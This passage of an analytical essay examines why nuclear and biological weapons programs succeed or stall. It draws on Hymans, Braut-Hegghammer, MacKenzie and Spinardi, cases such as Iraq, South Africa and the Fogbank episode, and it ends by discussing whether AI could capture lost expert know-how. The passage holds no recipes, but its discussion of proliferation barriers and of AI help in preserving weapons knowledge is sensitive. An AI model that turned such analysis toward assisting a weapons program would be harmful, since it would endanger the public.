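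Montgomery draws the opposite lesson about the technology. Given the program's many problems, he wonders how it produced anything useful, and he concludes that it was not a good test of whether genetic engineering could yield new weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not answer this point directly. In reply to Hymans, she attributes the failure to political intrusion, fragmentation, secrecy and poor coordination, which rather strengthens Montgomery's case, because a badly organized program is not a fair test of the science. But if the science of the 1970s and 1980s was not up to the task, the failure is weak evidence about organization. The more she uses the episode to show that organization mattered, the less she can use it to show the limits of the science.

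## Why did some nuclear weapons programs succeed quickly and others stall?

Two superpower programs are too few to separate the effects of bad organization from those of weak political backing or immature science. The nuclear record offers more cases, since by a common count seventeen states have made a dedicated attempt to build the bomb. A state that succeeds normally sets off a test explosion, which gives researchers a clear marker of success that Hymans could not find for biological weapons.

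### The Manhattan Project as an organization

Physicists on the American project expected the hard part to be producing enough fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and the weapon itself to be easy. Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

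Someone also had to persuade a government to pay for a weapons program. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) describes how physicists failed to interest the U.S. armed services in a weapon, and how a government Uranium Committee then accomplished little. The project moved forward only after Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for President Franklin Roosevelt, created three National Academy of Sciences committees to study the idea. When the third reported that a weapon was feasible within a reasonable time, Bush had the political cover he needed to ask Roosevelt for a full-scale effort.

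Groves then took over the work outside the laboratory, coordinating sites across the country and dealings with the British and Canadians. He had built the Pentagon, and Dennis calls his appointment inspired because he already knew how to assemble people and materials on that scale. Oppenheimer had to make the laboratory itself work. Groves preferred to tell scientists only what each needed to know, but Oppenheimer held regular meetings where staff from different divisions discussed one another's problems. When the plan for one of the two weapons proved unworkable, Los Alamos turned its full resources to another approach. This would probably have been harder if the divisions had been kept apart, because few people would have known who could help.

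The project also used skills that nobody at Los Alamos had to teach, because many Americans had related technical know-how before anyone had experience with atomic bombs. Dennis points out that amateur radio was a near-universal hobby among technically minded American men between the wars, so young physicists arrived able to build and repair electronics.

Later weapons programs could draw on American results but still had to build their own organizations. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American design from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, yet it took four years to copy the weapon, slightly longer than the original had taken. Much of that time went into creating an entire nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the US government founded in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory,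 is a clearer example of the effect of missing know-how. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge from Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. However, Dennis notes that they were attempting designs quite unlike those of Los Alamos, which makes it hard to tell whether the tests failed because the designers were inexperienced or because the designs were ambitious.

### A slowdown that few analysts expected

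In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans found that nuclear weapons programs became slower as knowledge spread, which suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle. He measures a program's efficiency by the number of years from the leaders' decision to pursue the bomb to the first successful test or, in rare cases, to the point when the state puts untested weapons into service. For a state that gives up, he counts the years until it abandons the goal.

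| Decision to build | Succeeded (years needed) | Ended without a weapon (years run) | Undecided in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 | none | none |
| 1970 or later | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 | Iran |

All seven early projects succeeded, but only three of the ten later ones did. Hymans puts the average time to success at about seven years for the early group and about 17 for the later one. Familiarity with nuclear technology does not explain the difference, since the Americans, Soviets and British started when the field was new, while most later states had run a research reactor for years before deciding to build a bomb. Wealth does not explain it either. Hymans calculates in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*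 (2013) that the states that failed were richer per head when they started than the states that succeeded.

The fall in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If the ten successes were distributed at random among the sixteen finished projects, the probability that all seven early projects succeeded would be about 1 in 100. This slightly overstates the evidence, because anyone choosing where to divide the list can see the results first. The evidence that later programs were slower is much weaker. The later average comes from only three programs, which took 5, 18 and 29 years, and the fastest, South Africa's, took less time than five of the seven early ones.

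Hymans acknowledges that the list needs some care. He took it from the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and made a few changes. They had classed Yugoslavia as a state that merely explored the idea. Hymans reclassified it as a dedicated attempt because its president, Josip Broz Tito, directly ordered a weapons project in 1974. Hymans suspects that they chose the lower category because the project failed. His suspicion is reasonable, but early failures could have been misclassified for the same reason. Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland are still listed as states that merely explored. If all three belonged with the dedicated attempts, the early success rate would fall from seven in seven to seven in ten, which is still higher than the three in nine for later projects that had finished.

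Counting abandoned programs as failures causes a different problem, because states also stop for reasons unrelated to how well the work is going. An Israeli air strike hit Syria's suspected reactor site in 2007, and the 1991 Gulf War ended Iraq's program. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Hymans's book in a roundtable (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), suggests that Brazil's need for a bomb faded as its security improved. Hymans replies that leaders often lose interest because a program is going badly. That probably happened in some cases, but the table does not distinguish states that could not build a bomb from those that no longer wanted one.

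### Why professional autonomy might matter

Hymans attributes the slowdown to how leaders treat their scientists. A nuclear project needs large numbers of educated people to do meticulous work for years and to share what they find. In his account, they do this when managers give them ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually through national pride. Threats and bribes instead lead scientists to shift blame and to care more about appearing to make progress than about making it.

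To explain why some leaders manage well and others do not, he borrows a distinction between two kinds of state from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and customs protect officials from political interference, so a leader cannot easily overrule the experts. In a "neopatrimonial" state, power belongs to one man and his circle, and officials expect him to interfere. A leader there who badly wants the bomb will meddle more, which slows the work. Most states that tried to build the bomb before about 1970 had legal-rational institutions, while most that have tried since then have had neopatrimonial ones. Poor management has therefore become a greater obstacle, even though the technology has become easier to obtain.

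China looks like an exception. It was poor, isolated and under Mao Zedong's personal rule, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and valued expertise above political reliability. Nie liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." Hymans argues that the project narrowly escaped disruption. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent scientists to work on farms and badly delayed a parallel project to build a nuclear submarine. Under a merely competent manager who met the original schedule, the bomb project would still have been unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began.

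In Yugoslavia, Tito sent many young scientists and engineers to train in Western laboratories from the early 1950s. Thousands of Yugoslav professionals left for good, including members of his original nuclear team. Others stayed but worked against the weapons effort, including the physicist Ivan Supek, who became a prominent antinuclear activist. Hymans thinks their training gave them careers and a reputation abroad that a secret weapons project would have endangered. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in McAllister and colleagues, objects that this case is about emigration and has little to do with meddling rulers. He adds that nobody can say how many scientists left on principle and how many for better pay.

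Fuhrmann accepts that autonomy helps but doubts that state institutions determine who gets it. He classes both the Soviet Union and China as neopatrimonial when they built their bombs, yet the Soviet project was the second fastest ever. The United States, which had the fastest, scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Hymans answers that institutions create tendencies that exceptional people can resist, that states lie along a spectrum, and that the index is too crude to rely on heavily. He also describes a power struggle within the Chinese leadership. The nuclear program did well when officials who favored orderly government were dominant and badly when Mao was.

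This makes the theory fit China better but also makes it harder to refute. If an analyst can find an orderly faction in any dictatorship that succeeds, no success will count against the theory. Hymans tries to avoid this problem by relying on what country specialists say about a state's institutions, but he admits that other researchers would find his judgments hard to replicate. Hibbs (2013) notes in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that the case histories show that good management matters, while Hymans's book aims to prove a far more ambitious theory of why projects are efficient or not.

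### Iraq: too much control or too little?

Iraq is the most important case in Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012), and other scholars interpret it very differently. Hymans begins with Israel's 1981 air strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Before the strike, Saddam Hussein had been dismissing and jailing nuclear officials. Afterward, he released the country's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge of a weapons project. The attack had stirred the scientists' national pride, and for a while the project went well.

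Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control of Iraq's program. Hymans describes him as almost a caricature of a bullying manager. He set scientists against one another, made them repeat finished work and demanded changes of direction that wasted their efforts. In 1987 he asked one team leader, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to build a first working centrifuge. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rushed centrifuge broke on its first test run. After about ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

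*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016), which summarizes a book based on archives and fieldwork, finds that scientists ran Iraq's nuclear program most of the time without interference from Saddam. Personal dictators weaken formal institutions to protect their own power, which leaves the state unable to plan a complicated project or review its progress. Saddam knew nothing about nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what suited them. In 1985 they promised a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline and blamed another agency. This was a blunder because Hussein Kamel ran that agency, and Saddam responded by giving him the nuclear program.

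In this version, Kamel did much less harm. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never carried out the threat. An internal reorganization in 1987, before he took over, was beginning to bring some progress. Kamel then ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

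Hymans dismisses that scenario because it requires a Saddam who would have stayed out of Kuwait and still cared about the program. When American bombing began in 1991, the regime made its top nuclear workers stay inside their facilities as human shields, which suggests that it placed little value on them. This is a fair point about Saddam's priorities, but it does not settle how capable the program was, because a state's engineers can make progress even while its leaders start a foolish war.

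The years before 1987 are the best evidence for choosing between the two accounts, and they favor Braut-Hegghammer's, as Kampani also argues in McAllister and colleagues. Saddam left the scientists largely alone for about six years, and they achieved little. Kampani blames Iraq's shortage of skilled people and industry, as well as Jafar, who compartmentalized information and preferred his own technical approach to a proven one. Hymans replies that the scientists were always under threat from Saddam. Fear could indeed make people hide problems without being ordered to. But if so, leaving scientists alone is not enough. Someone competent also has to check their work, and the scientists have to be safe when they answer honestly.

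Kampani thinks rulers' difficulty in judging their experts is a more basic problem than meddling. A ruler who can't judge his experts has to rely on other experts to do it, and a secret program operates outside the institutions that would normally provide them. Argentina's fusion project is an example, although Hymans does not count it as a weapons project. President Juan Perón gave Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, a laboratory on a remote island and plenty of autonomy, and no one was in a position to stop him. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, but Richter had misread his own experiment.

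### Libya, South Africa and the limits of good management

Libya's program failed for more basic reasons. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s. According to Braut-Hegghammer, scientists often did not turn up for work, and the regime could not easily dismiss them because it had so few of them. It also hired foreigners, including Egyptians. The Egyptians went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Libya and Egypt and apparently won better conditions. Telephones and photocopiers did not work, and nobody knew how to repair broken laboratory equipment.

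Libya later bought equipment and a weapon design from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a nuclear smuggling network. After Gaddafi gave up the program in 2003, international inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Hymans takes this as proof that a state can buy parts without being able to use them. Braut-Hegghammer reports that Libyan staff had left some equipment unopened because they feared the unreliable electricity supply would ruin it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant Libya gained nothing from the purchases.

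South Africa produced credible nuclear explosives despite apparently poor coordination, which is evidence against the idea that coordination decides whether a program succeeds. Its engineers, physicists, policymakers and soldiers worked "often at cross purposes and without coordination", according to the publisher's summary of Robert Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020). *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (Liberman 2001) counts six weapons, which the government scrapped in 1990–91. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, inspected the programs in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and had already contrasted South Africa with Iraq in *Two Substantially Different Approaches to Proliferation* (1996). He judged Iraq's program a "spectacular failure" for the money it spent.

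By Hymans's measure, South Africa's was the only efficient project launched after 1970. The same summary adds that the weapons it built came too late and served little purpose, much as the American biological program produced weapons its military had no use for. South Africa had a long-standing civilian nuclear program, and Mackenzie and Spinardi cite it as a program that took short cuts to some extent. Perhaps a modest goal and a solid scientific base can make up for a good deal of disorder. Bad coordination seems to do the most damage when a program is also short of skilled people, as Iraq's was.

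### Does foreign help speed a program up?

Hymans argues that foreign help does least for the states that most need it, those that cannot organize their own research. Well-run projects gain a great deal, as the Manhattan Project did from British scientists, while badly run ones gain far less and may even lose ground. The recipient still has to choose what to buy, tell experts from frauds and make the purchases work together. Dennis gives the example of Pakistan, which reportedly received a bomb design and some fissile material from China in 1982. As far as he can tell from press reports, this help did little to speed up the program, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb.

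Fuhrmann, whose book argues that peaceful nuclear assistance encourages proliferation, finds Hymans's theory of management much more persuasive than Hymans's claim that such assistance slows weapons programs by drawing scientists away. He struggles to think of any country besides Yugoslavia where this happened, and he expects that Iraq, Libya and Syria would have done better with more trained people. Hymans responds by citing Montgomery's chapter "Stop Helping Me", which he says supports his side with statistical tests on many cases. But help could be correlated with slow progress without causing it, because programs in trouble have the most reason to look for outside help. To test whether help causes delay, researchers have to compare programs that were doing equally well before any of them received help.

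How a program gets foreign help also seems to matter. Carrigan finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of their programs. Instead, they sent their own scientists abroad to train and brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Training abroad helps a program only if the trainees return and are willing to work on it, and many of the scientists Tito sent abroad from Yugoslavia never came back. Carrigan criticizes Western governments for worrying about Russian weapons scientists leaving for rogue states while paying little attention to who was entering Russia for training. By 2003, she reports, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

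### Other explanations for the slowdown

Export controls and inspections are the most obvious alternative explanation for the slowdown, which began just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Hymans replies that the treaty's controls were feeble until the early 1990s, and points out that inspectors and Western intelligence services missed most of Iraq's program until after the 1991 war. In an interview with Keck, *Jacques E. C. Hymans* (2012), he concedes that controls have had an effect in recent years.

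Hymans's reply deals with the treaty as an obstacle to buying equipment, but the treaty may have slowed programs in other ways. By making the bomb less respectable, it may have discouraged well-governed states from trying to build one, leaving only dictators with weak institutions to try. Hymans makes a similar point when he writes that the bomb now appeals mainly to paranoid and power-mad leaders. In that case, bad management explains why the later programs failed, and the treaty helps explain why badly managed states were the ones trying. The need to hide also forces a program to separate its people and avoid outside review, which makes it harder to manage well. The two explanations would then conflict less than Hymans suggests.

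Military attack and sabotage have a mixed record. The 2007 strike seems to have set Syria back severely, but American bombs mostly missed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991. Hymans thinks the 1981 strike on Iraq turned vague intentions into a dedicated weapons project. He advises against attacks because they give reluctant scientists a patriotic reason to commit themselves. That fits Iraq in 1981, but one case is weak evidence for a general rule.

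Access to fissile material is a more serious rival explanation. Analysts generally regard acquiring it as the hardest step, and a program without it cannot build a bomb however good its managers are. Hymans answers that the early states faced the same step with less experience and finished sooner. States have also succeeded by both main routes, so choosing the wrong route does not explain the failures. Fissile material may still be hard to get mainly because producing it requires so much organization. If a small group could produce it, Hymans's argument would be much weaker.

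Gas centrifuges are machines for enriching uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp draws on their history to argue that small teams in several countries developed working centrifuges with modest resources, and that export controls are a weaker barrier than governments suppose. But a working centrifuge is only the first step toward an enrichment plant, and Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without results. A small team is far easier to coordinate than the Manhattan Project was, but it still needs competent people and an employer they can be honest with. By Hymans's reasoning about the Soviet biological program, scientists on a small team may also be unable to avoid a ruler's meddling.

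The Nth Country Experiment shows how much a small group can do on paper. In the 1960s, Livermore asked a few young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. They produced a design that the laboratory considered credible, and built nothing. The result limits how much importance can be given to tacit knowledge, because people without weapons experience completed the design stage. But the experiment left out nearly all the work done by the organizations in Hymans's table, from producing the material to persuading a government to keep paying. Unlike Obeidi, the physicists also had secure jobs in a well-run laboratory.

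North Korea shows that a slow weapons program can still become dangerous. In 2012, Hymans saw the country's record as evidence that authoritarian management works badly, and told Keck that it had shown only a bare minimum of explosive capacity. North Korea has since carried out four more nuclear tests, the last in 2017. Bad management may have delayed the program by decades, but it did not stop a government that was willing to persist.

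### What carries over to biological weapons

Nuclear weapons programs include combinations of political support and management quality that are missing from the record of biological programs. The Manhattan Project and the first Soviet bomb project had both strong political backing and good management, and they finished in three and four years, respectively. France had capable scientists but wavering political support, and several prime ministers tried to shelve the decision to build a bomb, yet it succeeded in six years. Iraq had a determined ruler but poor management, and it failed. These cases suggest that a program can survive weak political support more easily than poor management. However, France also had far more industry and scientific talent than Iraq, so management does not fully explain their different outcomes.

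The quality of a state's institutions looks less decisive when we compare programs within one country. The Soviet Union built a nuclear bomb quickly but struggled with biological weapons for decades. The historian David Holloway, whom Hymans quotes, found that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy even under Stalin. Soviet biologists lost theirs under Lysenko. The United States also ran its nuclear project very well and its biological program poorly. Kampani asks why Iraq showed the opposite pattern, with its missile, chemical and biological programs doing better than its nuclear one, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the Iraqi biological program as a failure. Even so, how a government treats a particular group of scientists seems to predict results better than the type of government does.

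The comparison is weakest where Hymans and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley define success differently. Hymans counts a nuclear program as successful once it has produced a single explosion, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mostly faults the Soviet and American biological programs for weapons that fell short of military needs. Those biological programs would look much faster than they do in her book if one successful demonstration were enough, and several nuclear programs would look slower if success required a usable arsenal.

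Nuclear and biological programs also differ in scale. Most nuclear programs have needed large industrial sites to produce fissile material, and much of their trouble came from coordinating the people who built and ran those sites. Biological programs have no such minimum size, so they could probably be run by smaller organizations than the nuclear record suggests. Experience, however, may matter more in biology than in nuclear work. Livermore could judge a nuclear design from paper because the physics was well understood and the material behaves predictably. Living organisms are much less predictable, so it is harder to tell from a written plan whether a group could carry it out.

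## Can a weapons capability be lost when the people who built it leave?

A state that has built a weapon can later lose the know-how to build it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) agreed with many American strategists that the physics of nuclear weapons will stay in the textbooks, but doubted the strategists' conclusion that the weapons therefore cannot be uninvented. If designers also rely on tacit knowledge that they learn from one another, that knowledge can die with them. After a long enough gap, perhaps two generations, their successors would have to reinvent the weapon rather than copy it.

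### Judgment that nobody managed to write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff, mostly American, about unclassified matters for the article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprints almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. By the late 1980s, American designers had programs of 100,000 to a million lines for simulating an explosion, but they said these had not replaced personal skill. The programs left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, so the laboratories had to adjust them to fit the results of test explosions. A prediction within 25 percent of the measured yield counted as "pretty good". Someone still had to decide which parts of a simulation to trust in a particular case, an ability the designers called judgment.

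One weapons designer tried to write down what designers knew in a classified textbook but gave up, saying that the knowledge was too dynamic. A recruit with a good background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of fully experienced American designers in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy. Senior designers reviewed the younger designers' results, so a few retirements could remove both their own skills and the training and review they gave everyone else.

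Manufacturing also required judgment. When a component had a slight scratch, plant staff asked the laboratory whether it mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Written specifications were never complete enough to guarantee that a new batch would match the old one.

Documents did not let later programs copy the first one quickly. This was true of the Soviet program, which had Fuchs's description of the American bomb, but Britain's experience is stronger evidence. About twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the United States ended the collaboration in 1946, some of them compiled a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain from repeating the work. Early plans for a British atomic research establishment had assumed fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the program had more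 than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The program took five years from its start in 1947, longer than the Manhattan Project, and the resulting bomb differed from the original. The scientists could state the principles clearly, but they had not taken part in every side of the work and knew much less about how to carry it out.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that rebuilding after a long break would be more like these efforts than like following a recipe. They add that people who relearn a lost skill cannot be sure it is the same as the original. For example, modern archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools but can't fully check whether their methods match those of prehistoric toolmakers.

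### How far the argument goes

MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that weapons would be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". Unlike the first builders, anyone who tried again would know that the task is possible. Civilian nuclear power and conventional military work would keep training people in related skills. Nearly every known program was also meant to produce a lasting arsenal, so the record does not show how much know-how a less ambitious effort would need.

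MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The designers had a reason to stress judgment, because a proposed ban on nuclear tests threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably answer that the role of judgment was not denied by laboratory staff who favored a ban, or by computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. But nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, and simpler ones may require less judgment. Each country's development time also includes producing fissile material, so MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long design alone takes. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had, which suggests that tacit knowledge matters most for a country's first weapon.

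Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, later wrote that people can always dispute what this knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that their disagreements parallel their social interests. This is a good reason to be careful with claims from nearly everyone in the debate, because opposing sides can benefit from saying that weapons skills are easily lost. A laboratory can use that claim to seek money to retain its staff, and a campaigner can use it to argue that disarmament can last.

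In 2007, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, treated tacit knowledge as something people work out together, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi mostly describe it as something experts have and pass on. If Sims is right, counting retirements is a poor way to measure the loss. A group that keeps working on related problems might cope with losing an expert, but it might not cope with being split up.

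Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, accepts most of the argument but gives it less weight. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" that makes a program cost more, fail more often early on and take longer. He also points out that know-how can be built into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who could get it to work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it. A state that rebuilt its weapons after fifty years would therefore face different gaps in know-how than its predecessors did. Such equipment probably helps less with specialized weapons work than with ordinary biology, because thousands of laboratories wanted to copy DNA, which made the machine profitable to build. A part that only a few governments need has no such market, although weapons programs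 also benefit when computers and other general tools improve.

Nick Ritchie, a political scientist, treats skill as one part of a larger system. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), he argues that a state keeps its weapons only by continually funding factories, writing manuals, training recruits and winning over politicians, and that the system breaks down when these efforts lapse. He concedes that a state willing to do whatever it takes to rebuild could probably succeed, and he describes the reversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree. A state that dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and factories can rebuild fairly easily, whatever happens to its designers, but rebuilding would be much harder if it had also given up its means of production.

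The loss of weapons know-how would be a problem for one argument for disarmament, which holds that states without weapons could still deter one another through their ability to rebuild them. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, who warns that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". The more easily know-how decays, the less a state can count on this deterrent when it needs it.

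### Can simulation and records replace practice?

Better computers and decades of test data might make rebuilding easier, but US designers made a serious error in an early trial of relying on such tools. The trial came when the United States voluntarily stopped testing for three years from 1958. MacKenzie and Spinardi's older interviewees remembered that designers came to depend on their programs and trust them more, especially as senior colleagues left. One said that younger staff "really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an explosion showed that the designers had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons, which cast doubt on many others.

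Simulations have improved greatly since then, and the designers thought they now understood the effects that had misled their predecessors. But they said the weapons of that time had been more forgiving than modern ones. In 1993, when 22 current and former members of Los Alamos met to discuss the laboratory's future, one feared that, without tests, too many people would be willing to certify a weapon with little or no data.

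The United States had stopped testing the year before. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, describes them trying to train a new generation of designers on devices they could not test. Part of the challenge was to interpret results from the 1950s and 1960s that had long sat in filing cabinets, and even a new glue in an aging weapon could worry a design team (Gusterson 2005). The laboratories have continued to vouch for the arsenal, but this is only weak evidence against the gloomier predictions, because designers whose judgment had decayed might be just as confident as those with sound judgment.

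### Fogbank

Loss is easier to see in manufacturing, where a failure shows up in the product. In March 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported on the refurbishment of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The work required a classified material called Fogbank, which the US had last made in the 1980s. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The first refurbished warhead was completed a year late, in September 2008, and the agency spent almost $70 million solving the production problems.

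Missing knowledge was only part of the problem. The auditors found that the agency had foreseen the risk and drawn up a plan to reduce it, but had not carried out the plan effectively. Better management might therefore have avoided some of the delay, even if no retired workers had come back.

Los Alamos published its own account, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, later in 2009. Its investigators found that the original product had depended on something the original staff did not know was important. Nobody in the 1980s fully knew why the process worked, so even complete records of what the staff understood, and interviews with every one of them, would have left this out.

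The case shows that a weapons complex can lose the ability to make something it once made routinely, even when it still has money, buildings and many other skilled people. It also supports Dennis's view that such losses cause delay. The Americans recovered the capability at a cost that was small for a nuclear weapons program. A state that had disbanded its whole complex would have to recover many such capabilities at once, with fewer people to notice what was missing.

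### How fast do organizations forget?

Researchers have measured forgetting in ordinary industries, where they can count what workers produce. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), they treated a yard's experience as a stock that grows with each ship and shrinks with time. In simplified form,

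K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

where K is the stock of experience at the end of month t, q is that month's output, and λ is the share of the earlier stock that survives the month. If organizations never forgot, λ would be 1. One of their estimates was about 0.75, which means that a yard that stopped building would keep 0.75 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 3 percent of its experience, after a year.

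That figure may be far too pessimistic. Peter Thompson reexamined the same shipbuilding program in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found much slower forgetting. A simple calculation shows that the monthly rate of forgetting makes a great difference over the periods that matter for weapons.

| Experience lost each month | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 20 years |
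|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| 5% | 54% | 5% | almost nothing |
| 1% | 89% | 55% | 9% |

Even at a loss of 1 percent a month, most of the experience would be gone after twenty years without practice, roughly the length of the gap in the Fogbank case. But these studies measure efficiency, so a yard that had forgotten everything in this sense could still build a ship with about as much labor as its first one took. We therefore can't use the formula to determine when an organization stops being able to make something at all. The formula also applies one rate of loss to all experience, although a drawing in an archive presumably lasts longer than a team's habits.

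### Finding what somebody still knows

Whether AI can prevent such losses depends on whether the knowledge is in records that nobody can find or is known only to people whom nobody has asked. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are well suited to searching and combining written records, so they could plausibly help with something like the old test data in Gusterson's filing cabinets.

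Interviewing staff is a harder task. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent to reconstruct the missing description of a company's data table. The agent started with only the table's name and columns. It questioned employees, graded its own draft, looked for gaps and decided whom to ask next, giving priority to anyone a colleague recommended. In 864 simulations with companies of different shapes and sizes, it recovered the full description 94.9 percent of the time, and it could do so without reaching the specialist who had originally known everything.

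The same approach may not work as well after a real retirement, because the employees in the study were also language models. Real employees forget, misremember and sometimes hide what they know. The researchers also let the facts spread from the specialist through the company, much as a disease spreads through a population, before the agent began. In an organization that keeps its people apart, as the Soviet biological program did, fewer facts would have spread and more would have been lost with the specialist. The study shows that an agent can find out who knows what, which is the function of transactive memory. It provides little evidence about tacit knowledge in the stricter sense, because employees could put every fact into a sentence.

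In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) describes a prototype of the same name that is meant to collect knowledge before people leave. Its AI assistants remember the reasoning their users reveal while working and share it with colleagues' assistants on request. This could help with a long-standing problem with directories of expertise, which go out of date because busy people stop updating them. Sundaresan claims only that such a system captures "residues" of tacit knowledge. He thinks it cannot capture bodily skill or knowledge that a group holds collectively, and he has not yet measured whether it benefits an organization. He also offers an untested hypothesis that people may share less when a central system makes every contribution visible. That effect would probably be strong in a weapons program that punishes mistakes.

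### Learning from what experts do

The best evidence that AI can do more than collect what people say comes from mathematics teaching. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used conversations in which a novice tutor responds to a young student's mistake, along with experienced teachers' replies to the same mistakes. The researchers gave such conversations, with both sets of replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to write out the steps the experts seemed to follow. They compared its guidance with a three-step method that an earlier team had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

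They then recruited five groups of 100 people with no experience tutoring mathematics, and kept 85 to 99 in each group after exclusions. One group received no guidance, one received the experts' own method, and three received different versions of the model's guidance. Everyone replied to five student mistakes. Guidance the model had drawn from the conversations narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the experts' own account did. The result fits Polanyi's remark about tacit knowledge rather well, since the experts could evidently do more than they had managed to explain.

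This challenges the idea that nobody can write down what an expert cannot explain. The designer who gave up on his textbook was trying to describe his own judgment, and a model given his decisions might have found patterns he could not state. The researchers registered their plans for the study in advance, and newer models might do better than GPT-4o.

The result is still far from weapons work. The model mainly learned how experts communicate with students. GPT-4o scored the replies, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check, and nobody measured whether students learned more. Most importantly, the text fully showed the tutors' skill, with each mistake next to the expert's response. No such transcript exists for a machinist's touch or a team's habit of knowing whom to consult.

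An established weapons laboratory may have some records that AI could learn from. At 150 requests a month, Livermore's decisions about scratched components would amount to 1,800 cases a year for a single weapon system, each with a question and an expert's answer, if anyone kept them. A new program has no such records, so in this respect AI would help existing weapons states keep their know-how more than it would help newcomers acquire it, unless the records leaked.

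Even a laboratory with good records would struggle to tell whether a model had learned the right lesson from them. Tutors in other fields can judge a reply to a student within minutes, but without nuclear tests nobody can fully check a rule about whether an altered warhead will work. If a model answered fluently, like a retired expert, people could easily trust it too much, as they did the computer programs after 1958.

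In the Fogbank case, an AI model trained on everything the original staff knew would have repeated their misunderstanding of the process. It might have helped investigators think of explanations to test, but they would still have needed a laboratory, samples and skilled people to find out which one was true.

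## Does the organizational barrier also stop small and secret groups?

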